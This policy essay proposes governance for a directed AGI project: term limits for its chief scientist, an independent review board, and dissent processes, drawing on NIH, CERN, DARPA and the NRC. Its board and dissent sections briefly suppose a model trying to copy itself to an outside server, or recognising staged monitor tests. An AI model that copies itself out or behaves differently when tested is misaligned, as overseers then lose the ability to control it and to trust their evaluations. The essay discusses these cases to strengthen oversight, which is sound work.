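By Undark's count, the Trump administration fired, reassigned or declined to renew at least eight institute directors, including Koroshetz, in the year to March 2026. Undark's *At NIH, a Power Struggle Over Institute Directorships Deepens* quotes an email to staff in which the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, called Koroshetz's performance "exceptional" and said that the health department, which oversees NIH, had chosen a change of leadership. In February 2026 Lindsey Criswell, head of the arthritis institute, learned that the government had not renewed her five-year appointment either. This left 16 of the 27 institutes and centres without a permanent director, according to Information for Practice's *Another NIH institute loses its director* (2026).

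NIH had usually relied on search committees that included outside scientists to choose successors, but Undark's sources said it formed none for the latest round of appointments. In October 2025, a close friend of the vice president took over the environmental health institute without any apparent search.

Mike Lauer, who used to oversee NIH's grants to outside researchers, says that politicians see political control as a way to make an agency answer to voters. That argument is reasonable, and it should carry even more weight for a project that might build the most powerful technology in the world. But Lauer also warns of short-term thinking and lost expertise. A chief scientist who needs the government's approval every two years might hesitate, just before an election, to report that a model is unsafe. If the scientist did report it, the government could remove them without mentioning the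 report.

A single, non-renewable term prevents a government from using reappointment to pressure the chief scientist. It doesn't stop the government from dismissing the chief scientist early or choosing a loyal successor, and shorter terms create more vacancies. With two-year terms, a president could appoint two chief scientists in four years. If the drafters want short terms, they should give the appointment to a body whose members don't all change with the government, and require stated reasons for any early dismissal. The CMS constitution requires a two-thirds majority of votes cast to remove a spokesperson, with at least half of the voting institutions taking part. A similar rule could work for an AGI project's board.

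Vacancies also do damage. Fierce Biotech's *NIH loses yet another leader as heart, lung and blood director exits* reports that the genome institute still had an acting head ten months after its director left in March 2025. That is as long as the gap between training runs in the worked example. The infectious disease institute lost its director in spring 2025, and NIH did not announce a permanent one until November 2026, in *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026). Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reports that nearly all of the institute's other senior posts changed hands in the meantime. An AGI project that lost its chief scientist and all the deputies this way might have nobody left who remembered why the last safety assessment had worried people.

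### Agencies that expect people to leave

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has long treated turnover as normal and generally limits its scientific leaders to three two-year terms. In a 2016 document quoted by Undark, DARPA lists "short tenure and continual rotation" among the most important contributors to its continuing innovation. But DARPA is judging its own methods, and it has other unusual features that might explain its success. It mostly pays outside groups to do the research, so a new manager can start new projects while the old ones finish elsewhere, whereas a new head of an AGI project would inherit a single large system.

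Copying DARPA's limit of three two-year terms would be a mistake because six years is longer than the whole project in the worked example, so the limit would never force anyone out. All the pressure would come from the renewal decisions after years two and four, which would carry the political risks seen at NIH.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has historically borrowed many senior scientists from universities and industry for a few years at a time. These "rotators" often ran its main divisions, for up to four years. Jim Olds, who led the biology division from 2014 to 2018 after nearly a decade as an NIH scientist, thinks the system worked well and that long tenures made NIH more averse to risk. The second Trump administration has since reduced the number of rotators and put permanent staff in charge of the divisions, so NSF is no longer a clear example of rotating leadership.

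Rotation caused problems at NSF. The agency matched its visitors' outside pay, which was expensive, and in 2015 its inspector general told a House committee about difficulties in managing conflicts of interest. In an AGI project these conflicts could be severe. Many qualified candidates would come from AI companies and might own shares in them, and someone in a two-year post has to think about their next employer almost from the start. A charter with short terms needs rules on shareholdings and on where a chief scientist may work afterwards. The post also needs to pay well enough that people accept those rules.

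### Elected leaders in physics

The Large Hadron Collider experiments are closer to an AGI project in scale, since thousands of people depend on one machine. One of these experiments, CMS, has unusually detailed rules for handing over the post of spokesperson, its top scientific role. Its member institutions elect the next spokesperson at least six months before the current term ends, and the winner can attend all the main meetings during the overlap. The winner also nominates one or two deputies, whom two boards must approve. Most areas of work have two coordinators whose terms start a year apart, so one of them always knows the job. The previous spokesperson keeps a seat on the management board.

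Leadership of ATLAS has rotated less regularly. The ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS Management* lists Peter Jenni as leader from 1992 to early 2009, for the first three years together with Friedrich Dydak. Jenni therefore led the experiment throughout the detector's design and construction. Regular turnover began after he left the post, and the next four spokespersons each served two two-year terms. The fifth since Jenni, Stéphane Willocq, took over in March 2025, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Steering ATLAS forward with new management* (2025).

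The best-known example of regular rotation in big science comes from an experiment that had already built its machine, whereas an AGI project would be building for as long as it ran. A defender of long terms could reasonably cite Jenni, who stayed for more than 16 years and handed over a working detector. But physicists could test each part of the detector as they went, and a mistaken design would have produced bad data rather than a dangerous machine. The case for keeping the same leader during construction is weaker when nobody is sure that the plan is right.

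Four of the five people who followed Jenni had served as deputy spokesperson first. This sensibly preserves experience, but it also means that each leadership helped prepare the next. In physics it probably does little harm, because a spokesperson can't easily impose a theory on thousands of scientists whose own universities employ them. If the deputies in an AGI project all come from the main line, promoting them could keep one paradigm dominant through any number of handovers. The charter could require that at least one deputy come from a minority agenda, or that the appointing body interview candidates from several paradigms.

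Other posts at ATLAS turned over much more slowly. Marzio Nessi was technical coordinator and Markus Nordberg was resources coordinator for 12 years from 2001. Both worked under Jenni and then stayed for all four years of the next spokesperson, Fabiola Gianotti. At CMS, the spokesperson appoints the people in charge of money and technical coordination in agreement with CERN, but they must be CERN staff.

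Long service in these posts keeps knowledge in the experiment, but it can shift power towards the people who stay. A chief scientist who arrives for two years may depend on a resources manager who has allocated compute for ten and knows which requests can be delayed. This is another reason to apply the term limit to the power to allocate compute as well as to the top post.

Elections would work poorly in a directed AGI project. CMS holds a secret ballot in which each institution, or group of institutions, has one vote, and most voters have an employer outside the experiment. In a directed project the voters would be employees, and most of them would work on the main line, so a vote of the whole staff could entrench a paradigm while appearing fair. Giving each agenda one vote would help, but the chief scientist could gain votes for the main line by splitting it into several agendas.

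### Terms counted in training runs

In the worked example, a major training run begins every ten months of the five-year charter, from month 0 to month 50. A five-year term would not limit the chief scientist's tenure, because it would end when the charter does. A two-year term would span 2.4 training runs (24 ÷ 10), which is a problem because the post would pass to a new person at a different stage of the work each time.

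The first handover comes in month 24, four months after the third run begins. The second comes in month 48, two months before the sixth and final run, when that run's design is probably settled. The third chief scientist would therefore be responsible for a run that someone else had planned.

It would be better to count terms in runs. Suppose each run needs six months of training and one month of safety assessment, which leaves three months to prepare the next. A chief scientist could then serve for two runs and leave after the second safety assessment.

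| Term | Handovers | Runs begun under each chief scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | None | 6 |
| Two years | Months 24 and 48 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Two runs | Months 17 and 37 | 2, 2 and 2 |

With two-run terms, each new chief scientist has three months to change the plan before the next run begins. This could matter a great deal if the minority team finds a serious flaw in month 12. Under two-year terms, the chief scientist who chose the flawed approach is still in office when the third run starts in month 20. If terms last two runs instead, a successor with less reason to defend that approach takes over in month 17 and can review the finding before the third run.

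A chief scientist whose term is counted in runs could stay longer by delaying the second run or calling it an extension of the first. The charter should define a major run by how much compute it uses, and someone outside the chief scientist's chain of command should apply the definition. The charter should also set a latest end date for each term, such as month 24 for the first. If that date falls during a run, the board could extend the term until the assessment is complete, but the chief scientist should not be able to start another run or close an agenda during the extension.

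Three chief scientists in five years is still a lot. Each will need time to learn the job, there may be few qualified candidates, and a correct main line could suffer if every newcomer wants a fresh start. Three-run terms would produce only one handover, in month 27, and might be better if the project has strong checks elsewhere. If those checks are weak, the extra disruption of two-run terms seems worth accepting.

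### Handing over in the middle of a run

A handover during training is dangerous because the new chief scientist has to judge a system that is still changing, using reports from people who may want the run to continue. Those reports may omit some of the most useful knowledge, such as an odd result that the previous chief decided to watch. If something goes wrong, each chief can plausibly blame the other. The new chief may also be tempted to abandon a sound run because it belongs to a rival paradigm, or to finish a bad one because stopping would waste hundreds of millions of dollars.

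An overlap like the one at CMS would reduce these risks. If the board chose the successor six months ahead, that person would join in month 11, just after the second run begins, and could follow the run from training to the safety assessment. Until the handover, the outgoing chief would keep the power to decide, while the successor would have full access to the results and could record objections. At the handover, the successor should also receive a written list, checked by the teams concerned, of unexplained results, unresolved objections and refused requests for compute.

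A chief scientist may die, resign or lose the job halfway through a run, whatever the rotation schedule. The charter should name a stand-in in advance and define their powers, so that the project doesn't go ten months without clear direction under an acting head. The stand-in needs the authority to pause or stop the current run immediately, but should not start the next one until the board has appointed a new chief scientist. This limit also gives the board a strong reason to appoint one quickly.

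## Setting up an independent scientific review board

A chief scientist who takes over in month 17 of the worked example has three months to decide whether the plan for the next run is sound, and most of the people who can advise on the plan helped write it. A review board can give a second opinion, because its members are scientists outside the chief scientist's chain of command who assess the project's direction. But having a board isn't enough if the project's leader sits on it, as Markram did on all of the Human Brain Project's several advisory boards.

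### Reviewing safety and reviewing direction

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that votes at checkpoints on whether a particular model is safe enough to proceed. If the same board also reviewed the choice of alignment agendas, it could end up doing the chief scientist's job with less time and less knowledge of the details. Rejecting a safety case delays the model, which is usually the safer outcome. But if the board rejected the main line of research, the project would still need a plan for the next run, and the board would have to supply one.

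The two reviews also happen at different times. In the worked example, the safety vote before the third run comes around month 20, when the design is finished and no alternative is ready. A review of direction has to start months earlier, while the project can still change what it trains. Members who had approved the direction in month 13 might be reluctant to reject the resulting model in month 27. Two boards with different members therefore seem better. One could stop a model, and the other would examine the research plan and report to whoever appoints the chief scientist.

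### Who appoints the members, and who can get rid of them

CERN has had a board of the second kind, the Scientific Policy Committee, since 1954. Four of its eight original members were Nobel laureates, according to CERN's *Welcome to the Scientific Policy Committee*. It advises the CERN Council, through which the member states govern the laboratory and appoint its Director-General. Its responsibilities include advising on research priorities and how to divide effort among them.

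Under CERN's terms of reference (CERN, 2023), the Council appoints most members of the Scientific Policy Committee for a single four-year term and replaces about half of those members every two years. A seven-person selection committee proposes one candidate for each vacancy. The Scientific Policy Committee picks three of the seven, and the other four are normally people who used to hold senior posts, including the previous Director-General but not the current one. This stops the current leader from choosing friendly reviewers, but it gives people who ran the field a few years earlier much of the choice. That may do little harm in particle physics, where researchers mostly agree on who counts as an expert. In alignment, a similar committee might appoint five excellent people who had all learned the same approach.

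Hastings-Woodhouse proposes modeling the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one political party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. These rules balance political parties, but a board that reviews alignment research also needs a balance of research paradigms. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting members from independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. These groups mostly run experiments on existing models, so a board drawn only from them might have nobody inclined to ask for a mathematical proof.

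JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, chooses its own members. In 1995 it concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without the small test explosions that the Pentagon wanted a test-ban treaty to allow. President Clinton backed a complete ban that August. JASON's conclusion was not the only influence on his decision, but it gave him technical grounds for overriding the Pentagon. Appointing a board independently doesn't help much, however, if someone can cut off its money.

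But JASON depended on its sponsors. DARPA dropped it in 2002 after JASON refused to admit members DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then under Michael Griffin, declined to renew the contract, and a spokesperson said the change made economic sense. JASON survived because another customer, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, stepped in, but the board of a directed AGI project would have only one customer.

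A government can also abolish a board. Six committees, each covering a field such as fusion or nuclear physics, advised the US Energy Department's Office of Science until the department replaced them with a single committee in autumn 2025. Their advice had sometimes changed the department's plans. In 2014 the particle physics committee endorsed a report that called for making the main US neutrino project international, and this led to the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment. One committee may cost less and consider different fields together more easily, but it has room for fewer specialists in each. Because the department had created the old committees at its own discretion, it could close them without showing that they had given poor advice.

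The charter should therefore fix the board's budget for all five years and pay it through a body that the chief scientist doesn't control, such as the legislature. It should also limit members to one term. CERN's committee has to meet at least once before each ordinary Council session, which suits a laboratory that plans decades ahead. In an AGI project, reviewers might need several weeks of close study every ten months. That is too much work for volunteers, so members would need proper pay.

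### What the board may see

CERN's Director-General must give the Scientific Policy Committee any available information it needs for its work. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. This is safer because a duty to answer questions only helps reviewers who know what to ask. A chief scientist could answer every question honestly without mentioning that a minority team had asked for compute three times and got none. Members should be able to read experiment logs and refused requests, and to talk to staff without a manager in the room.

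In a secret project, the officials who grant security clearances could keep a critic off the board by delaying that person's clearance. CERN avoids this problem because it does no military work. A charter could set a deadline for each clearance decision and require written reasons for a refusal, which a judge or legislative committee could examine.

Members also need to talk among themselves. When CERN's Scientific Policy Committee meets in closed mode, the Director-General and the other managers stay away unless the chair invites them. By contrast, minutes from CERN (2000) list the Director-General, Luciano Maiani, as present at a closed session of the committee that oversaw experiments at the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP). He was about to decide whether to shut the collider down.

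### Advice or a veto

LEP occupied the tunnel where CERN planned to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2000, shortly before LEP was due to close, its detectors recorded possible signs of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades. CERN let LEP run for six more weeks. The evidence grew stronger but, CERN Courier reported, was still slightly short of a discovery. LEP's physicists asked for another year. The committee's minutes include an estimate that this would be enough for a discovery if the signal was real.

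On 3 November the committee found the evidence inconclusive. Maiani recalls in CERN's *At work on LEP, the world's most powerful electron–positron collider* that the Research Board and the Scientific Policy Committee then reached similar verdicts, which left the decision to management. The New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics* carried an unconfirmed report that the Research Board had split nine to nine, with one abstention. Maiani feared that in September 2001 the evidence would still be inconclusive, the finances would be worse and the LHC would be delayed, and by 4 November he had written to the chair of the Scientific Policy Committee, "I am not going to go this way."

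On 17 November a committee of the Council noted the physicists' request and the divided views of the scientific committees. It supported Maiani because there was no consensus for changing the programme. Many researchers were furious, and some complained in Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) that Maiani had given no convincing scientific reasons.

Maiani's decision to close LEP turned out to be right. In 2012 the LHC's experiments found the Higgs boson at a mass that LEP could not have reached, so the earlier signs had been misleading. A board with a veto might have delayed CERN by a year. But an advisory board can do little to constrain a leader when its members disagree, because a tie leaves the existing plan in place, and in an AGI project that plan would usually be the chief scientist's.

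The Scientific Policy Committee has also supported risky choices. Maiani and Bonolis (2017) call it far-sighted for recommending a difficult proton–antiproton collider in the 1970s, which was later used to discover the W and Z particles. In neither case did the committee change a Director-General's mind. It may have done so at other times, but its papers are confidential by default, so outsiders would struggle to find out. Nobody has abolished or seriously weakened the committee in more than 70 years, perhaps partly because it leaves the hardest decisions to others.

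NASA tried to create a stronger check after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. The accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. Griffin, whose Pentagon office later dropped JASON, became head of NASA in 2005. The agency then moved much of the authority to its field centres, which also did much of the shuttle programme's work.

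In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not fight the decision, because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station. The flight ended safely. In February 2009, however, managers postponed another launch after engineers and safety officials asked for more analysis of a valve. Engineers and safety officials could therefore change NASA's plans, but only if the people in charge were willing to listen.

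A binding vote makes sense at an AGI project's safety checkpoints, where a wrong approval might be irreversible. Hastings-Woodhouse would accept a simple majority instead of a supermajority for reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test. For research direction, requiring the chief scientist to respond to the board seems more suitable than giving the board a veto. The Energy Department, for example, must answer the nuclear facilities board's recommendations but can reject them. A charter could also give the chief scientist 30 days to reply in writing and let the body that appoints the chief scientist settle any remaining disagreement. The board should also be able to order a specific experiment before the next run, since testing a disputed claim about a model is often the most useful response to it.

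In the worked example, the board could take up the minority team's finding in month 13, order a test with results due by month 16, and send its advice in month 17. A chief scientist who used the full 30 days would reply in month 18, leaving two months for an appeal before the third run begins.

### Agendas, conflicts and minority reports

The chair of CERN's committee prepares each agenda in consultation with the Director-General. Consultation is sensible because managers know which decisions are coming up, but they could also use it to keep unwelcome topics off the agenda. JASON had a similar weakness, since it mostly studied questions that its sponsors wanted answered. The board's charter could let any two members put an item on the agenda. It could also require a review of the main line before every major run, even if nobody asks for one.

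Rules for financial conflicts are fairly easy to write, and the limits on a chief scientist's shareholdings and later jobs could also apply to board members. Scientific commitments are harder to handle, because most people who understand an alignment agenda well have worked on it or on a rival one. If the charter excluded all of them, the board might not be able to follow the arguments. The US weapons laboratories have partly avoided this problem by reviewing one another's designs, but that requires a second team with similar skills. Without such a team, a board can at least disclose its members' past work and limit how many come from any one paradigm.

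CERN's rules bar Council delegates from serving on the committee, and a chair with a conflict on a particular item hands over to the vice-chair. But the chairs of several other CERN committees, including those that examine proposed experiments, are automatically members. They bring valuable knowledge, but they may have to judge their own committees' advice. The equivalent in an AGI project would be letting the head of an internal review panel vote on the board's verdict about that panel's work. It would be safer for the board to hear that person as a witness, without a vote.

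CERN's committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by simple majority. Its chair summarises the discussions for the Council, but the terms of reference don't provide for a written minority report. An AGI board needs one, because the dissenting members may be the only ones trained in the paradigm needed to detect the problem. If three members support the main line and two interpretability researchers think the model is hiding something, a summary that "most members were satisfied" leaves out the most important information. The appointing body should receive the votes and the minority's full reasons, and the public should get a version with only the security details removed. Publication may make some members more cautious or stubborn, but a secret minority report would be too easy to ignore.

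### Safety committees and auditors at AI companies

AI companies have had mixed results with their own boards. Google announced an outside ethics council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the company gave the committee power to delay releases. But a board's formal power can fail when the staff side with the leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week.

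External auditors will soon be more common. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

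The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist. The commitments are voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

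Even excellent auditors would not replace a scientific review board. Suppose a project has a monitor that should flag any attempt by a model to copy itself to another computer, and the project requires it to catch 95% of attempts. An auditor can stage 200 attempts, count the alarms and check whether anyone responded. If the monitor catches only 150, or 75%, it has failed. The auditor can conclude this without a theory of alignment because the project has already specified what the monitor should do.

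Someone judging a paradigm has no such standard, and has to ask whether catching staged attempts is good evidence about a model that could recognise the staging, and whether another research programme would produce better evidence. An auditor might report that every control works as intended while the project's approach is failing. Audits are still useful because a sound approach can fail through careless execution, but their results shouldn't count as evidence that the approach is sound.

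### How well experts judge alignment proposals

Reviewers may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study was designed to test whether AI models can judge safety research, which first required finding out what human experts preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

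Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement across all judgments was 49%. It reached 68% only in comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures apply to clear-cut cases, whereas a board would more often face close ones, because a project can reject obviously weak proposals without a board.

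The researchers had less time than a board would have. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. With more time, a board could avoid some of the mistakes. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work.

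More time would help less with the two largest causes of disagreement. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. People from different alignment paradigms disagree about much the same things, and all ten researchers came from two institutions, so a board with a wider range of members might agree even less.

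Experts in other fields also have trouble agreeing. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts score 50 research proposals and found a correlation of 0.56 between their scores, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In *InsightPro* (2026), the average correlation among three experts who scored 72 ideas was 0.57. They agreed least on soundness, which an alignment board would probably care about most.

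AI models can't yet settle these disagreements. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the labels 60% of the time. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, except on soundness. *IdeaScientist* found that AI judges differed in how much they favoured proposals from models in their own family. A board could still use models to look for missed objections, but it shouldn't let the project's own model decide which agenda deserves support.

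### What five reviewers add

If each reviewer picks the better of two agendas 77% of the time, a board should do better than any one of them. Suppose five reviewers vote and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if five, four or three of them are right:

0.77⁵ + 5 × 0.77⁴ × 0.23 + 10 × 0.77³ × 0.23² ≈ 0.27 + 0.40 + 0.24 ≈ 0.92

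Suppose a board of five scientists decides by majority vote, and each member is right 77% of the time. If their errors are independent, the board will be right about 92% of the time. But if all five share the errors of one school of thought, they will always vote together, and the board will be right no more often than a single member, with the other four adding only an appearance of agreement.

| Five reviewers, each right 77% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
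|---|---|
| All independent | 92% |
| Two always vote alike, the other three are independent | 87% |
| Three or more always vote alike | 77% |

If three members share the same errors, they can outvote the others every time, so adding two independent members doesn't change the board's decisions. This supports a rule that no more than two of five members may come from one alignment paradigm. In practice, reviewers' errors partly overlap, because even rivals read the same papers and may share assumptions that nobody in the field has questioned.

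The calculation treats 77% as accuracy, but Baig and colleagues measured agreement with labels, which may themselves be wrong. If two equally accurate people judge independently, 77% agreement is equally consistent with each being right about 87% of the time or about 13%. People who share a mistaken paradigm could agree on everything and always be wrong. Nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have led to safer AI. Accuracy could also be much lower on close questions. If it were 53%, a majority of five independent reviewers would be right only about 56% of the time.

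The voting rule affects which mistakes a board makes. Suppose five independent reviewers are voting on whether a model is safe, and each is right 77% of the time whether it is safe or not. Under a simple majority, they would approve an unsafe model about 8% of the time. If approval takes four votes, that falls to about 1%, but they would also hold back a safe model about a third of the time. This trade-off may be reasonable at a checkpoint. Requiring four votes would be a bad rule for changing the direction of research, because two members could keep a failing main line of research in place. If all five reviewers share the same errors, they would approve an unsafe model 23% of the time under either rule.

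## Protecting scientists who disagree

If every member of a review board shares a mistaken assumption, another vote won't reveal it. Someone else has to point it out, and that person may well be a junior researcher on a minority agenda whose manager reports to the chief scientist. The researcher needs a way to contest the project's direction, get a proper answer and keep their job. Existing protections for people who speak up mostly deal with other problems.

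### Hazards, wrongdoing and scientific disagreement

If an engineer sees a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, the project's leaders need to hear about it within minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, the US government's system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

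If the engineer's manager deletes the log to hide the attempt from the board, that is wrongdoing. An investigator can find out who deleted the log and which rule the deletion broke. Whistleblower laws mainly address cases like this.

A scientist who contests a judgement may have no incident or culprit to report. For example, an interpretability researcher might think that the main line's training method will stop working once models can recognise tests, while the chief scientist has read the same papers and sincerely disagrees. Nobody has broken a rule and nothing dangerous has happened yet, so an investigator looking for misconduct would soon close the case. But a mistaken paradigm survives when disagreements like this are dismissed, so they are the kind a charter most needs to protect.

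US law poorly protects federal employees who disagree with policy. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reviews the channels through which staff at six federal agencies can contest policy, and reports that whistleblower law does not always protect such dissent. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles retaliation claims from federal employees, told POGO that it was "untested" whether the law protects someone for using a dissent channel. POGO gives the example of an employee who objects when the Energy Department closes a programme for detecting nuclear explosions. A court might treat the objection as a warning about public danger, or only as a debatable opinion about policy.

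Contractors face a similar problem. Federal law protects them if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger could be hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is and when it might happen.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends modeling the AGI project's dissent channel on the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civil nuclear power. The NRC created the process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown.

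Under the NRC (2023) directive, a dissenter normally has to discuss the problem with managers first. If that fails, the dissenter sends a written statement to the programme manager. The statement has to identify the agency position in dispute, explain what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and propose alternatives. The programme manager screens the statement and may try to settle the matter informally. Contractors can file too. The process applies only to established positions, so staff who object to a draft use a separate procedure called non-concurrence.

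If the two sides can't agree, a panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. The dissenter may provide a list of candidates, and one member should come from it. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and can never be the dissenter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped to form the disputed position. Its members first write a short summary of the issues and ask the dissenter to agree to it, which makes them less likely to replace the dissenter's question with an easier one. They can then inspect records, interview staff and consult outside experts.

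The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed position normally makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners, but a contractor can't. Whoever hears the appeal can review it however they like, without forming a new panel.

The main weakness is that the person responsible for the disputed position makes the first decision. If an AGI project copied this rule, the chief scientist could end up deciding on objections to their own plan. According to POGO, the Energy Department has a stricter rule, which requires an official to get approval from someone more senior before departing from the panel's recommendations. But its panels can consist of one person, so neither agency's process is a complete model.

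The NRC's deadlines would also be too long. The table applies them to the minority team's finding in month 12 of the worked example, at 21 business days a month.

| Stage | NRC goal, in business days | Month when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and attempt at informal settlement | 20 | 13 |
| Choosing the panel | 10 | 13 |
| Panel report | 75 | 17 |
| First decision | 30 | 18 |
| Filing an appeal | 15 | 19 |
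| Appeal decision | 77 | 23 |

The third training run begins in month 20, so the appeal would end almost three months too late. The NRC can move faster when safety requires it, but POGO found that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, rather than the 120 days the agency recommended.

After one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the reactor to keep running without it for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how staff opposed these approvals through the differing professional opinion (DPO) process. At its usual speed, the process would have produced an answer long after the 62 days had ended. An AGI project should therefore let staff contest a training plan while it is still a draft.

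### How often a dissent changes a decision

NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions over about the previous ten years, with 24 decisions and one withdrawal. It did not report how many of the 24 decisions changed anything. Seven of the nine dissenters who answered a survey said the process had added value to the final decision, but a dissent can add value without changing the outcome.

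POGO found few public success stories across the six agencies, although it says that policy changes and clarifications are not uncommon at the NRC. In 2019 an NRC employee objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel. The agency rejected the objection, and without a right of appeal the dissent would have failed. After an appeal, the executive director credited the employee with prompting several important changes to the agency's processes.

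*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, found wide agreement among interviewees that the NRC would keep its dissent programmes even if they never changed a decision. They thought staff should have a formal way to express a view and get a response. That is reasonable for a regulator, but an AGI project would also need its dissent process to prevent mistakes. Harrison also warns against judging the programmes by the number of cases, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. If nobody files a dissent for a year, staff may be afraid to, or they may be settling their disagreements informally. A board would learn more from the share of dissents that led to a new experiment or a changed plan.

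Even a rejected dissent can help outsiders. In a September 2026 letter, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, questioned the NRC's sweeping revision of its regulations. They asked for every DPO and non-concurrence about the changes, and for management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Because the agency keeps these records, Kaptur and Murray did not have to find the dissenters first. An AGI project should send such files to its review board automatically.

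The process takes up experts' time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argues that the agency must hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them. This would matter in an AGI project, where the few people qualified to sit on a panel would have urgent work of their own. Harrison's interviewees sensibly wanted to keep the process open to everyone already eligible, but spend less effort on the less important cases.

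### What happens to people who use the process

The NRC has surveyed its staff unusually often about dissent, but the results conflict.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, on non-concurrence | Staff who had used it | About three-quarters reported worse performance reviews, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 32% said managers had fully considered their views |
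| 2014, on DPOs | Nine of the 12 dissenters still at the NRC | Eight said that the agency had treated them fairly, and six had received an award |
| 2015, on safety culture | Staff across the agency | 20% did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation |
| 2016, on DPOs | Staff who had filed one | All reported at least some negative consequences |

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives the figures for 2013, and POGO gives those for 2015 and 2016. So few people have filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) that a few answers can change the result. The favourable 2014 survey left out people who had already quit, some perhaps because of how managers had treated them. All four surveys record what people believed, and they may be mistaken, since a dissenter can get a poor review for an unrelated reason.

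In its own study of reprisal, released with *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the NRC concluded that fear of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. Lochbaum (2018) drew a stronger conclusion, stated in the title *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The NRC's more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, but fear alone can silence people. In figures the NRC published in 2014, nearly two-thirds of staff either worried that using the DPO process could harm their careers (18%) or weren't sure (46%).

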